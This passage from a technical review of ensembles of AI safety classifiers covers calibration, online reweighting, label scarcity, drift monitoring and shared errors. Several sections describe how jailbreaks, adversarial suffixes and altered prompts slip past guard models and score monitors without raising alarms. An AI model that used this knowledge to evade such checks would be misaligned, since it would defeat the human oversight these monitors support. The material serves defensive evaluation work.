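Another test used paraphrases in styles that the training had not included, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Among responses that the original model confidently labelled "safe", the share with at least one paraphrase that changed the label fell after training for three of the six models and rose for the other three, including Granite Guardian 8B, where it rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. A model that is consistent on familiar paraphrases may not be consistent in an unfamiliar style, and it can also be consistently wrong.

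LLaDA-Guard, developed by Lek and colleagues, hides some of the words in a text and measures how well a language model can reconstruct them when told that the text is safe, and again when told that it is unsafe. It uses the difference between the two log-probabilities as the log-odds of "unsafe", instead of having the model predict a label. Because the evidence comes from many words, one suggestive phrase has less influence on the result. In the test with identical safe responses, switching to an unsafe prompt raised LLaDA-Guard's rate of unsafe verdicts by 6 points and Qwen3Guard's by 42.

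Lek and colleagues' scoring method may account for their classifier's lower calibration error. The method improved F1 and AUPRC over ordinary label prediction from the same trained model, but they did not report expected calibration error (ECE) for that comparison. The base model or the training data could therefore be responsible for some of the difference in calibration.

### Calibration without labels

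Even after correction, nobody can verify that a classifier is calibrated on new data without labels from that data or assumptions about how it relates to the old data.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts in a language that none of its staff can read, and A gives every one a score of 0.02. If 20 of the prompts are unsafe, A is right on 98% of the 1,000 and its ECE is zero. If 600 are unsafe, A is right on 40% and its ECE is 0.58. The prompts and the members' scores and internal features are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only these must return the same estimate of A's accuracy. That estimate will be wrong by at least 29 percentage points in at least one of the cases.

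A better language model could narrow the possibilities by reading the prompts, but the system would then rely on that model's accuracy in the new language. An input's distance from the training data can give developers reason to doubt classifier A's confidence, but it doesn't show how often A is right. Disagreement with classifiers B and C is also useful evidence if developers know something about how often B and C err and whether they err together.

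Developers can measure calibration on new traffic if only the mix of inputs has changed and every kind of prompt in that traffic also appears in the labelled data. They can then weight each labelled example by $P_{\text{new}}(x)/P_{\text{old}}(x)$. If 1% of 2,000 labelled prompts are in Swahili and half of new traffic is, each Swahili prompt counts 50 times, and the estimate will be imprecise because 20 prompts carry half the total weight. If the labelled data contain no Swahili, the ratio is undefined and weighting cannot show how well calibrated the classifier is on Swahili prompts. Even after training on 12 datasets, the correctness models of Faulkner and colleagues still gave poorly calibrated probabilities on a withheld one.

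A hundred labelled prompts in the new language are easily enough to distinguish an accuracy near 60% from one of 98%. If the prompts are chosen at random and labelled correctly, the standard error at 60% is about 5 percentage points. But it is hard to know which prompts to sample before the shift has caused harm.

### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Weights arguably don't require calibrated probabilities, as long as the most reliable member gets the most weight. Rankings can be useful even when probabilities are not. In Hu's comparison, OLMo-2 7B had a lower ECE than Gemma-2 9B (0.127 against 0.168), but Gemma's confidence was much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's decisions reduced Gemma's error rate from 17.3% to 8.4%, while OLMo's was still 24.7%.

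These results concern how one model ranks different items, while an ensemble has to rank different members on the same item. Temperature scaling preserves the first ranking but can change the second. Suppose A's confidence is above 0.99 on nearly every English prompt and 0.98 on prompts in the new language. A is correctly less confident on the unfamiliar prompts, where it is least reliable. But its 0.98 exceeds B's 0.90, so a system that compares their confidence ranks A above B.

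Developers could replace each member's confidence with its percentile among that member's own recent predictions. A's 0.98 would then become a low percentile. This method needs no labels, but it discards differences in accuracy, because a poor member has as many predictions in its top tenth as a good one. The method also fails if A is as confident in the new language as it is in English. Hu has released every model's decisions and confidence on the same items, which researchers could use to measure how often the more confident of two disagreeing models is right.

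Even a perfect ranking doesn't determine the decision. Suppose half of all inputs are unsafe and three members err independently. The most reliable member returns "unsafe", and the other two return "safe". Bayes' rule gives different answers depending on how reliable they are:

| Accuracy of the three members | Probability that the input is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 0.75, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.36 |

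Both rows have the same ranking and labels, but the system should follow the best member in the first row and the other two in the second. A hard gate avoids this problem because it only has to find the best member, although that member is probably wrong in the second row. A ranking also doesn't show whether the gate's chosen member is reliable enough to act on, or whether the system should send the input to a fallback.

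## Updating the weights after deployment

Labels from live traffic can reveal errors that no test before launch would have caught. If reviewers label some of the requests in the new language, the system can lower A's weight as A's mistakes accumulate, without anyone having to retrain A or find out why it fails.

### Exponential weighting

AEGIS includes a rule for these updates. Ghosh and colleagues, at NVIDIA, treat moderation as a series of rounds with one input each. Every member starts with a weight of 1. In each round, the system picks one member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and acts on that member's label. A reviewer or another model then supplies the right label, and the system updates every weight:

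$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_i}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the member's loss, taken below as 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. At the researchers' setting of $\eta = 0.05$, an error reduces a member's weight by about 5%. If B errs in every round and A never does, B's weight falls to a tenth of A's in about 46 rounds, because $e^{-0.05\times 46}\approx 0.1$. The error rates of real members differ less, and with rates of 15% and 5%, the same drop takes about 460 rounds on average.

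The system randomly chooses which member to follow because, if it always followed the one with the largest weight, an attacker who identified that member could send only inputs that it misclassifies.

The usual measure of success is regret, the expected number of errors the system makes beyond those of the best single member in hindsight:

$$R_T = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{I_t,t}\Bigr] - \min_i \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_{i,t},$$

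where $I_t$ is the member picked in round $t$. With a suitable learning rate, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log K}$ for $K$ members and $T$ rounds. The standard bound for losses between 0 and 1 is $(\ln K)/\eta + \eta T/8$. For three members, 10,000 rounds and a learning rate of 0.05, this is about 84 errors. If the best member made 500, the system would make at most about 584 on average. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, so distribution shift can't break it.

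But the bound only promises performance close to that of the best single member over the whole period. It promises nothing about any particular input. Suppose 90% of traffic is in English and 10% in Swahili, with these error rates:

| | English | Swahili | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Better member for each language | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |

Classifier A is the best single member, so the weights settle on A and the system gets 40% of Swahili prompts wrong. Its regret stays low because regret compares the system's errors only with those of the best single member, so it is also low if every member does badly. A system with a language detector could keep separate weights for each language, although only a tenth of the labels would then update the Swahili weights.

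### When the best member changes

Exponential weighting can respond slowly when traffic changes. Suppose classifier A is right and classifier B is wrong for 200 rounds, which leaves B with about 1/22,000 of A's weight. If the traffic then switches to a language in which B is right and A is wrong, B needs another 200 rounds to match A's weight, and the system makes about 186 errors in the meantime. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it increases A's lead as much as it speeds up B's recovery.

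Ghosh and colleagues also suggest a learning rate that shrinks over time, $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln K/t}$ in round $t$. With their update rule, this slows recovery further because later rounds count for less than earlier ones. B would need about 560 rounds to undo the same lead.

They propose a perturbed version to make switching easier. They describe the perturbation as a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, but the formula they print has no random term:

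$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_i} + e^{-e^{-1/\eta}}.$$

At their setting of $\eta = 0.26$, the added term is 0.98 for every member in every round. Adding even a constant helps, because it stops any weight from shrinking towards zero. In the example, B's weight would settle at about 4.3 while A's grew to 197, and B would overtake A after 12 rounds in the new language instead of 200. The drawback is that the system would still pick B about 2% of the time at the end of A's good period.

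An older method, fixed share, does this more deliberately. Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, describe it along with several relatives. After each update, the system takes a fraction $\alpha$ of every member's weight and divides the total equally:

$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w_i + \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_j w_j.$$

With $\alpha = 0.001$ and a learning rate of 0.05, B would keep about 1% of the total weight through A's good period and overtake A after about 80 rounds.

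Fixed share also has a stronger guarantee, which compares the system with the best sequence of members. For log loss, if the best sequence divides $n$ inputs into $m$ segments with one member each, the extra loss is at most

$$n\,H(\alpha^*,\alpha) + m\ln K,$$

where $\alpha^* = m/(n-1)$ is the actual switching rate and $H(\alpha^*,\alpha) = -\alpha^*\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha^*)\ln(1-\alpha)$. For 10,000 inputs, five segments and three members, the bound is about 48 when $\alpha$ equals $\alpha^*$, or 0.005 per input. Nobody knows the switching rate in advance. A variant called universal share learns it from the data, but its running time grows with the square of the number of inputs, which rules it out for a busy service.

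These remedies need long runs of similar inputs. If English and Swahili prompts alternate, the weights cannot adjust to one language before a prompt arrives in the other, so the system needs a gate or separate weights for each language.

### Limiting the cost of a confident error

AEGIS's update uses only the members' labels, so it penalizes a wrong answer equally at any confidence. A system can instead multiply each weight by $q_i$, the probability that member $i$ assigned to the correct label. This is Bayes' rule, and it keeps the ensemble's total log loss within $\ln K$ of the best member's. It also adapts quickly, since a single label for the request in the running example would cut A's weight from an equal share to about 1% of the total.

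One very confident error can then reduce the weight of a usually good member to almost zero. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A gives an unsafe request a score of 0.0001 while B gives it 0.90. If the next prompts are all in English, and A gives the right label 0.98 while B gives it 0.90, A's weight will take 107 prompts to catch up with B's.

Koolen and de Rooij describe a remedy from the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk. It assumes that the best member makes a wild prediction at a known rate $\alpha$, and adds a "safe" expert that always gives every outcome the same probability. With two labels, this is equivalent to replacing each score $p$ with

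$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.05, no score can fall below 0.025 or rise above 0.975. A then needs only 43 English prompts to recover from the same error. The method suits a member that occasionally makes extreme errors. If A is wrong about most requests in a new language, it should lose its weight there, and the safe expert slows that loss.

### What the AEGIS test covered

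Ghosh and colleagues tested both of their update rules on prompts from OpenAI's moderation test set, presented one at a time, with GPT-4 supplying the feedback in place of human reviewers. Both rules approached the performance of the best member, and they report that the perturbed rule does better if the best member changes.

All the prompts came from one dataset, so the test gives little evidence of how the rules would handle a new language or a new kind of attack. GPT-4 is also an imperfect judge. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 prompts about critical harms, its accuracy was 89%, compared with 97% to 100% for the three guard models that its feedback was supposed to rank. On prompts like these, the update would sometimes penalise a guard model for a correct answer. Ghosh and colleagues consider an automated judge less suitable than a compliance team.

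### Scarce and late labels

AEGIS alternates between two phases because no compliance team can label every input. In the adaptation phase, every member runs, reviewers label each input, and the weights change until regret stabilises. In the much longer compliance phase, staff monitor the best member's performance and the others don't run, which also reduces costs. With 200 adaptation rounds for every 10,000 compliance rounds, reviewers would label about 2% of inputs. A shift early in a compliance phase could affect thousands of decisions before the weights changed, unless staff noticed it.

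Another option is to spread the labels out and choose them carefully. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) study a system that routes each prompt to one of $K$ chatbots and gets feedback on only $m$ of $T$ prompts. They assume that each chatbot's expected quality is a linear function of the prompt's $d$ features, so the system acts as a gate that learns during use. When the feedback covers every chatbot's answer to the chosen prompt, regret is at most of order $dT/\sqrt{m}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so four times as many labels halve the bound. When the feedback covers only the answer the user received, the bound is $\sqrt{K}$ times larger. A safety ensemble can usually get the smaller bound, because one label is enough to check every member that has scored the input.

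At regular intervals, their algorithm requests feedback on the most informative of all past prompts. It keeps a matrix $V$ that summarises the prompts that already have feedback, and picks the prompt $x$ that maximises $\det(V + xx^{\top})$. Suppose English prompts have features (1, 0) and Swahili prompts (0, 1). After feedback on 50 English prompts, $V$ might be a diagonal matrix with entries 51 and 1. Another English prompt would raise the determinant from 51 to 52, while a Swahili prompt would raise it to 102, so the algorithm requests feedback on the Swahili prompt.

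This partly solves the problem of choosing which prompts to label after a shift, provided that the features separate the new prompts from the old ones. By contrast, the regret of an algorithm that requests labels only for the current prompt can grow in proportion to $T$ if the prompts that arrive at feedback times are unlike the rest.

Wei and colleagues tested their method on the quality of chatbots' answers, not on safety. They also assumed that feedback arrives as soon as the system requests it. If reviewers take two days and a service handles 5,000 prompts a day, the system makes 10,000 decisions before it can learn from the first error.

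### Labels only on flagged inputs

Moderation teams often review only the prompts the system flags, so they don't see the unsafe ones it misses. Suppose 1,000 prompts arrive in a new language and 100 are unsafe. Classifier A flags 20 of the unsafe prompts and no safe ones. Classifier B flags 45 safe prompts and 90 unsafe ones, including the 20 that A flagged.

| Prompts that reviewers label | Errors recorded for A | Errors recorded for B |
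|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80 | 55 |
| Only those that A flags | 0 | 0 |
| Only those that B flags | 70 | 45 |

If classifier A makes the decisions, both classifiers appear perfect, so the weights never change. Exponential weighting can get stuck in this state because the more often the system picks A, the fewer of A's misses are labeled.

User reports have a similar bias. People complain when a filter blocks a harmless request, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it. *LiSA* (2026) argues that occasional user reports are poorly suited to retraining, and instead organises them into reusable structures that guide a fixed guard model.

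The standard correction is to label a random sample of the inputs that the system lets through and count each label once for every input it represents. When the system relies on A, reviewers could label 5% of the 980 prompts it lets through and count each label 20 times. They would find about four of A's 80 misses, so their estimate of the total would be right on average but have a standard error of about 39. If harmful prompts are rarer, the sample has to be much larger. Reviewers can sample more heavily where ensemble members disagree, as long as every input has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

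### Retraining members over time

New weights can't help when every classifier in the ensemble gets worse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of decline with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The miss rate of a detector trained only on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

They then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, the same as with human labels, while the unchanged detector caught 95.8%. This worked because the attacks changed slowly enough that each week's version could label nearly all of the next week's prompts correctly.

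The detector performed less well when it started from weaker labels or could adapt less. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Never retrained | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main detector, one month of initial labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Main detector, one week of initial labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| Smaller language model | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
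| Final layer only, rest of model frozen | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

In the second and fourth rows, retraining the detector on its own labels gave worse results than not retraining it. Keeping only the half of the data the detector was least certain about also lowered its result, from 99.8% to 97.8%, probably because those labels were the most likely to be wrong.

Self-training failed on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested the detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two automated attacks absent from the dataset. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. A separate method, active monitoring, caught 51% and 79%. It takes prompts that have already drawn a harmful response, replaces the harmful request with ten others while keeping the surrounding text, and checks whether a small chatbot answers them. If the answers cover at least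 five kinds of harm, the surrounding text is probably a jailbreak.

Active monitoring uses a separate toxicity classifier to find harmful responses. The researchers considered using their own detector instead, but it would have excluded the jailbreaks it misses. The same bias arises when reviewers label only flagged inputs.

The dataset probably makes self-training look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from just 76 templates, which the researchers sampled by their popularity on a website and combined with different harmful requests. The researchers also assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector.

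Using an ensemble's own decisions as labels for reweighting can also reinforce its mistakes. In the running example, the logarithmic pool gives the harmful request a score of 0.43 and labels it "safe". An update based on this label would raise A's weight and lower the weights of B and C, so the next such request would get a lower score.

### Monitoring scores without labels

A system can watch for changes in a classifier's scores while it waits for labels. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a preprint with a single author, tests this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

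$$D = \sup_s \bigl|\hat F_{\text{recent}}(s) - \hat F_{\text{ref}}(s)\bigr|.$$

$\hat F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$, and $D$ is the largest difference, over all $s$, between that share in the recent scores and in a fixed reference set. If 95% of the reference scores are at most 0.2 but only 70% of the last 100 are, $D$ is at least 0.25. The monitor raises an alarm when $D$ exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams without any shift and took the 97th percentile of the highest $D$ from each stream.

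The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 from a different source. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change and raised none on a paired stream without a shift. All the other runs failed because of false alarms, either before the change or on the paired stream. With a window of 100 scores, the mean detection delay was 39.7 prompts.

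The delay varied a lot between classifiers. The table gives the mean number of prompts before an alarm for four of the five shifts, averaged over windows of 100 and 200.

| | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Mixed-language prompts | Public jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28.4 | 32.2 | 23.5 | 36.5 |
| Text-Moderation | 34.6 | 33.2 | 24.8 | 25.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.6 | 93.9 | 42.4 | 27.9 |
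| ShieldGemma | 85.6 | 83.3 | 27.6 | 27.7 |

These delays apply to an abrupt and nearly complete change. In a simulation where the new prompts made up only part of the traffic, the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time only when they reached 20% of traffic. CUSUM, a test that adds up small deviations over time, achieved that rate at only 4%, but took about 930 prompts.

An alarm shows that the scores have changed, but the classifier may be as accurate as before. Most of Leong's shifted prompts were harmful and all the reference prompts were harmless, so a classifier that correctly gave the harmful ones high scores would set off the alarm. More varied harmless traffic can also set it off. When Leong added code, creative writing and long conversations to the harmless traffic, the false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on similar traffic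 brought the rate down to 2.6%.

Accuracy can also collapse without setting off an alarm. Leong tested DeBERTa's monitor on 22 attacks that had made DeBERTa score harmful prompts as safe. The monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs because the scores looked much like those of ordinary safe prompts. In the running example, A's errors could go unnoticed for the same reason if A gives 0.02 to both harmful requests in the new language and harmless English prompts.

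An alarm from a member's monitor is therefore a good reason to start a new labelling phase early, but not enough reason to cut that member's weight. Each member needs its own alarm threshold, and the member whose alarm comes first is not necessarily the least reliable.

### Conformal prediction after an alarm

Leong also tested whether a system could adjust its decisions after an alarm without waiting for labels. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single label. For each labelled calibration example, it computes one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. It then finds a cut-off $\hat q$ that about 90% of these values don't exceed. On a new input, the set includes every label whose probability is at least $1-\hat q$. If $\hat q$ is 0.4, a probability of 0.70 for unsafe gives the set {unsafe}, while a probability of 0.50 gives an empty set.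 The system abstains unless the set contains exactly one label.

If new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, the set includes the right label about 90% of the time, a rate known as coverage. Under covariate shift, the usual correction weights each calibration example by the density ratio $r_i = P_{\text{new}}(x_i)/P_{\text{old}}(x_i)$, as in the earlier method for measuring calibration on a new mix of inputs. Leong's version sets the cut-off to

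$$\hat q = \inf\Bigl\{q : \sum_{i:\,a_i\le q}\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j+1}\ge 0.9\Bigr\}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for the new input. The original method uses that input's density ratio instead of 1, so its guarantee doesn't apply to Leong's version.

Leong estimated the ratios by training a logistic classifier to tell new inputs from old ones by their embeddings, then clipped the ratios to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four safety classifiers, every ratio hit the lower limit, which had the same effect as not reweighting at all. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, and there were only a few hundred examples. With so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups that small, even when they come from the same distribution. The logistic classifier therefore gave every calibration example a near-zero probability of being new. The system does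 not report this failure.

A control test supports this explanation for Text-Moderation. Leong split its old data at random into two groups with no real difference between them. The logistic classifier still separated them with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but its AUC on held-out examples was 0.53, close to chance. Dimension can't be the whole explanation, since DeBERTa's embeddings also have 768 dimensions and did not collapse.

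Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, restored useful ratios. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's ratios collapsed again at 64 dimensions, and both models' ratios collapsed at 128. Leong measured the recovery only for this kind of shift.

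The improvement may also be less useful than it looks, because a system that abstains by returning both labels always includes the right one. It can therefore reach full coverage by abstaining on every input, and Leong did not measure how often the system abstained. The correction also assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that assumption failed here because the calibration examples were all harmless and the new ones were all harmful.

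## Errors the classifiers share

Weights only shift influence between members, so they can't correct a decision that every member gets wrong, as MoJE's results on new datasets showed. The more often the members fail together, the less any weighting scheme can gain.

### The oracle gate as a bound

The oracle gate, which Lee and colleagues used to measure SafeRoute's possible gain, errs only when all the members err. Its error rate is

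$$P(\text{oracle wrong}) = P(E_1 \cap E_2 \cap \dots \cap E_K),$$

where $E_i$ is the event that member $i$ is wrong. No real gate that picks a single member can do better.

Suppose three members are each wrong on 20% of inputs and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when at least two of them err, which happens on $3(0.2)^2(0.8) + 0.2^3$, or 10.4%, of inputs. The oracle gate is wrong only when all three err, which happens on $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of inputs.

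Now suppose 10% of inputs are in a language on which all three members always fail. To keep each member's overall error rate at 20%, its error rate $r$ on the other inputs must satisfy $0.10 + 0.90r = 0.20$, so $r$ is 1/9. If the members err independently on those inputs, the majority vote is wrong on $0.10 + 0.90\,[3r^2(1-r)+r^3] \approx 13.1\%$ of all inputs, and the oracle gate is wrong on $0.10 + 0.90\,r^3 \approx 10.1\%$.

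| Errors of three members, each wrong 20% of the time | Majority vote | Oracle gate | Most a gate can gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% | 0.8% | 9.6 points |
| Shared on 10% of inputs | 13.1% | 10.1% | 3.0 points |
| Always shared | 20.0% | 20.0% | none |

Testing the members one at a time gives the same accuracy in every row. To tell the rows apart, developers have to run all the members on the same labelled inputs and count how often the members fail together.

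The oracle's error rate can also be misleadingly low. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) gives an example with five simple classifiers, the best of which was right on 53.5% of inputs. The oracle was right on 99.5%, because at least one of the five was nearly always right by luck. With two labels, an ensemble of one classifier that always returns "safe" and one that always returns "unsafe" has an oracle error rate of zero. *Online local pool generation for dynamic classifier selection* (2018) notes that real selection methods have difficulty finding a correct member even when the ensemble is certain to contain one.

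The bound applies to picking a member, and to weighted averages that use the members' own threshold. A committee that adds up evidence can beat it. For example, if 7% of inputs are unsafe, three calibrated members with independent evidence might each give an input a 0.40 probability of being unsafe. At a threshold of 0.5, all three would label it "safe". But each score multiplies the starting odds of 0.07/0.93 by about 8.9, so the three together give a probability of 0.98. This calculation assumes the evidence is independent, so it is least trustworthy where shared errors are common.

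### Measuring the overlap

The usual measure of overlap is the correlation between two members' errors. If both have error rate $e$, it is

$$\phi = \frac{P(E_i \cap E_j) - e^2}{e(1-e)}.$$

In the example with the new, unreadable language, any two members are both wrong on 11.1% of inputs, compared with 4% if their errors were independent, so $\phi$ is 0.44. The members err independently on all the other inputs, so the correlation comes entirely from the mix of languages. A validation set without that language would show no correlation.

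A panel of $K$ members with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$ is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for nine language models acting as judges. Their average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. If further judges had the same correlation with the rest, no number of them could raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

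All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. The judges tended to return the label "contradiction" too often, which accounted for 51% of the confusions on the items all nine got wrong. These were not safety classifiers, but a guard-model ensemble whose members all lean towards "safe" would have the same problem.

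### Common data, base models and policies

Classifiers trained on the same public datasets may learn the same shortcuts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. Six of them contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could get many labels right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. The probes' AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from datasets withheld from training. Fomin did not test whether different probes failed on the same prompts, but probes that rely on the same shortcut probably would.

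A shared base model is another likely cause. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%, and the agreement rate was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company.

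More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the leaderboard with the 60% figure, agreement was 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation above average in accuracy than when both were average. Coming from the same company was associated with an increase of only 2.2 points. Choosing members from different companies may therefore add less diversity than it seems to. These percentages don't apply directly to safety classifiers, because two classifiers with only two labels always agree when both are wrong. The more important measure for them is how often both are wrong.

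*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architectures as causes. But the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two models gave every event a probability close to 0.5, their errors would be almost perfectly correlated even if nobody could have forecast better. The figures therefore overstate how many mistakes the models share.

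Safeguards can also depend on the same model without sharing training data. The seven safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* all surround one chatbot, and the study treats whether they fail together as an empirical question.

Labelling policies also cause shared errors. In one experiment, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard model for chatbot responses, relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe examples. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the model began to treat whole topics as safe. Ensemble members trained on those labels would probably miss the same harmful responses.

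Some errors that the classifiers appear to share come from the benchmark's labels. When the developers checked 3,107 errors from an intermediate version of the model, they judged 66.6% to be genuine. They removed benchmark labelling mistakes and disagreements over policy before using the rest for training. If a benchmark labels a harmless prompt "unsafe", every member that correctly lets it through counts as wrong, and so does the oracle gate. Evaluators should therefore check the labels of inputs that all members appear to get wrong before concluding that the ensemble needs a new member.

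### Committees of different models

*HeteroGuard* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a committee of different models judges safety better than copies of one model. The study formed all 20 possible committees of three from six general-purpose language models with four to nine billion parameters. Each committee decided by majority vote whether a chatbot's response was harmful. The baseline was three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, whose answers could differ only through random sampling. The table gives the median over the 20 mixed committees.

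| Chatbot judged | Recall, mixed committees | Recall, three copies | False-alarm rate, mixed committees | False-alarm rate, three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 43.6% | 49.6% | 3.5% | 5.4% |
| GLM-4-32B | 41.4% | 51.4% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| phi-4 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.5% | 37.9% | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.2% | 36.6% | 12.9% | 4.8% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the two GLM chatbots, for which the mixed committees had higher precision and fewer false alarms. They argue that the committees did not achieve this just by flagging less, but recall also fell, by 6 and 10 points. On the two Qwen chatbots, the mixed committees caught more harmful responses but had lower precision. In every row, the type of committee with higher recall also raised more false alarms. Differences in how readily the judges answer "harmful" could produce this pattern without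 any benefit from diversity.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues did not test three copies of any of the other five judges, so the results do not separate the effect of variety from the effect of replacing Llama. The labels also came from a single large Qwen model, and one of the six judges is a smaller Qwen model. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. An independent model agreed with the Qwen labels on 99 of 100 sampled responses, but the large Qwen model had labelled only nine of the 100 as harmful.

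One case illustrates how combining different models could help. A chatbot wrote a story about a sexist boy being humiliated, and the reference label for the story is "harmful". All three copies of Llama voted "safe", but in a committee of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, the other two models voted "harmful" and outvoted Llama.

### Vision-based safety filters

Simulated driving provides better evidence for variety. Tabbara and Sibai (2024), in *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, trained classifiers that use camera images to judge whether a car's current state or next action is safe. Each classifier builds on one of two pretrained image models: CLIP, trained on images and captions from the internet, or VC1, trained partly on video for robotics. The table shows the average of majority-vote accuracy on safe and unsafe cases, computed from their results.

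| Task and training method | CLIP only | VC1 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, iDBF | 77.3% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| States, SABLAS | 77.3% | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| Actions, iDBF | 69.9% | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Actions, SABLAS | 72.3% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Actions, DH | 62.2% | 61.1% | 59.2% |

Using both image models, CLIP and VC1, helped with two of the three training methods. CLIP's classifiers were better on safe cases and VC1's on unsafe ones, so their errors partly cancelled. With the DH method, both versions wrongly rejected most safe actions, and the combined vote rejected even more. This bias came from the training method, so using a different image model couldn't correct it. The ensembles with both models also had twice as many members, which may account for a little of the gain.

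Single classifiers with eight to ten times as many parameters as an ensemble member did worse than the VC1 ensembles on unsafe actions. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the large classifiers overfitted the limited data.

They then trained classifiers on four simulated towns and tested them on three others. The measure below is the reduction in loss compared with the average member.

| Improvement over the average member | Familiar towns | Withheld towns |
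|---|---|---|
| States, SABLAS, majority vote | 19.1% | 9.7% |
| Actions, SABLAS, majority vote | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| States, iDBF, majority vote | 11.5% | 5.2% |
| Actions, iDBF, majority vote | 2.4% | 0.9% |

The ensembles kept an advantage in the withheld towns, but it was smaller in every case. This would happen if the members shared more of their errors there, although Tabbara and Sibai did not measure the overlap. All these classifiers used VC1, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second image model helps under shift. The towns also had similar accident patterns, so the shift was mild.

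### When disagreement reveals an error

If two classifiers fail on different inputs, their disagreement can reveal an error by one of them. Leong, whose monitor for shifts in scores appeared in the previous section, also tested this idea on 49 harmful prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe after deliberate changes to the text. Leong's system compared DeBERTa's score with a second classifier's and raised an alarm if the gap was larger than on 95% of unaltered inputs.

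With Llama Guard 3 as the second classifier, the system flagged 37 of the 49 prompts. When Leong made random changes of the same length instead, it flagged only six, so strange text alone does not explain the flags. Text-Moderation, which belongs to the same model family as DeBERTa, did better, flagging 46. Across all pairs of four classifiers, shared model family explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement. This result does not support assuming that different architectures help, though four classifiers are too few to rule out a benefit.

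Leong also compared GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 on 50 harmful prompts. Both models generally judged the content harmful, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78, and the system flagged only one prompt. The models were right, so there was no error to reveal, but they would also have agreed if both had been wrong. Agreement therefore doesn't show whether a decision is correct or a shared error, although disagreement can show that at least one classifier is wrong.

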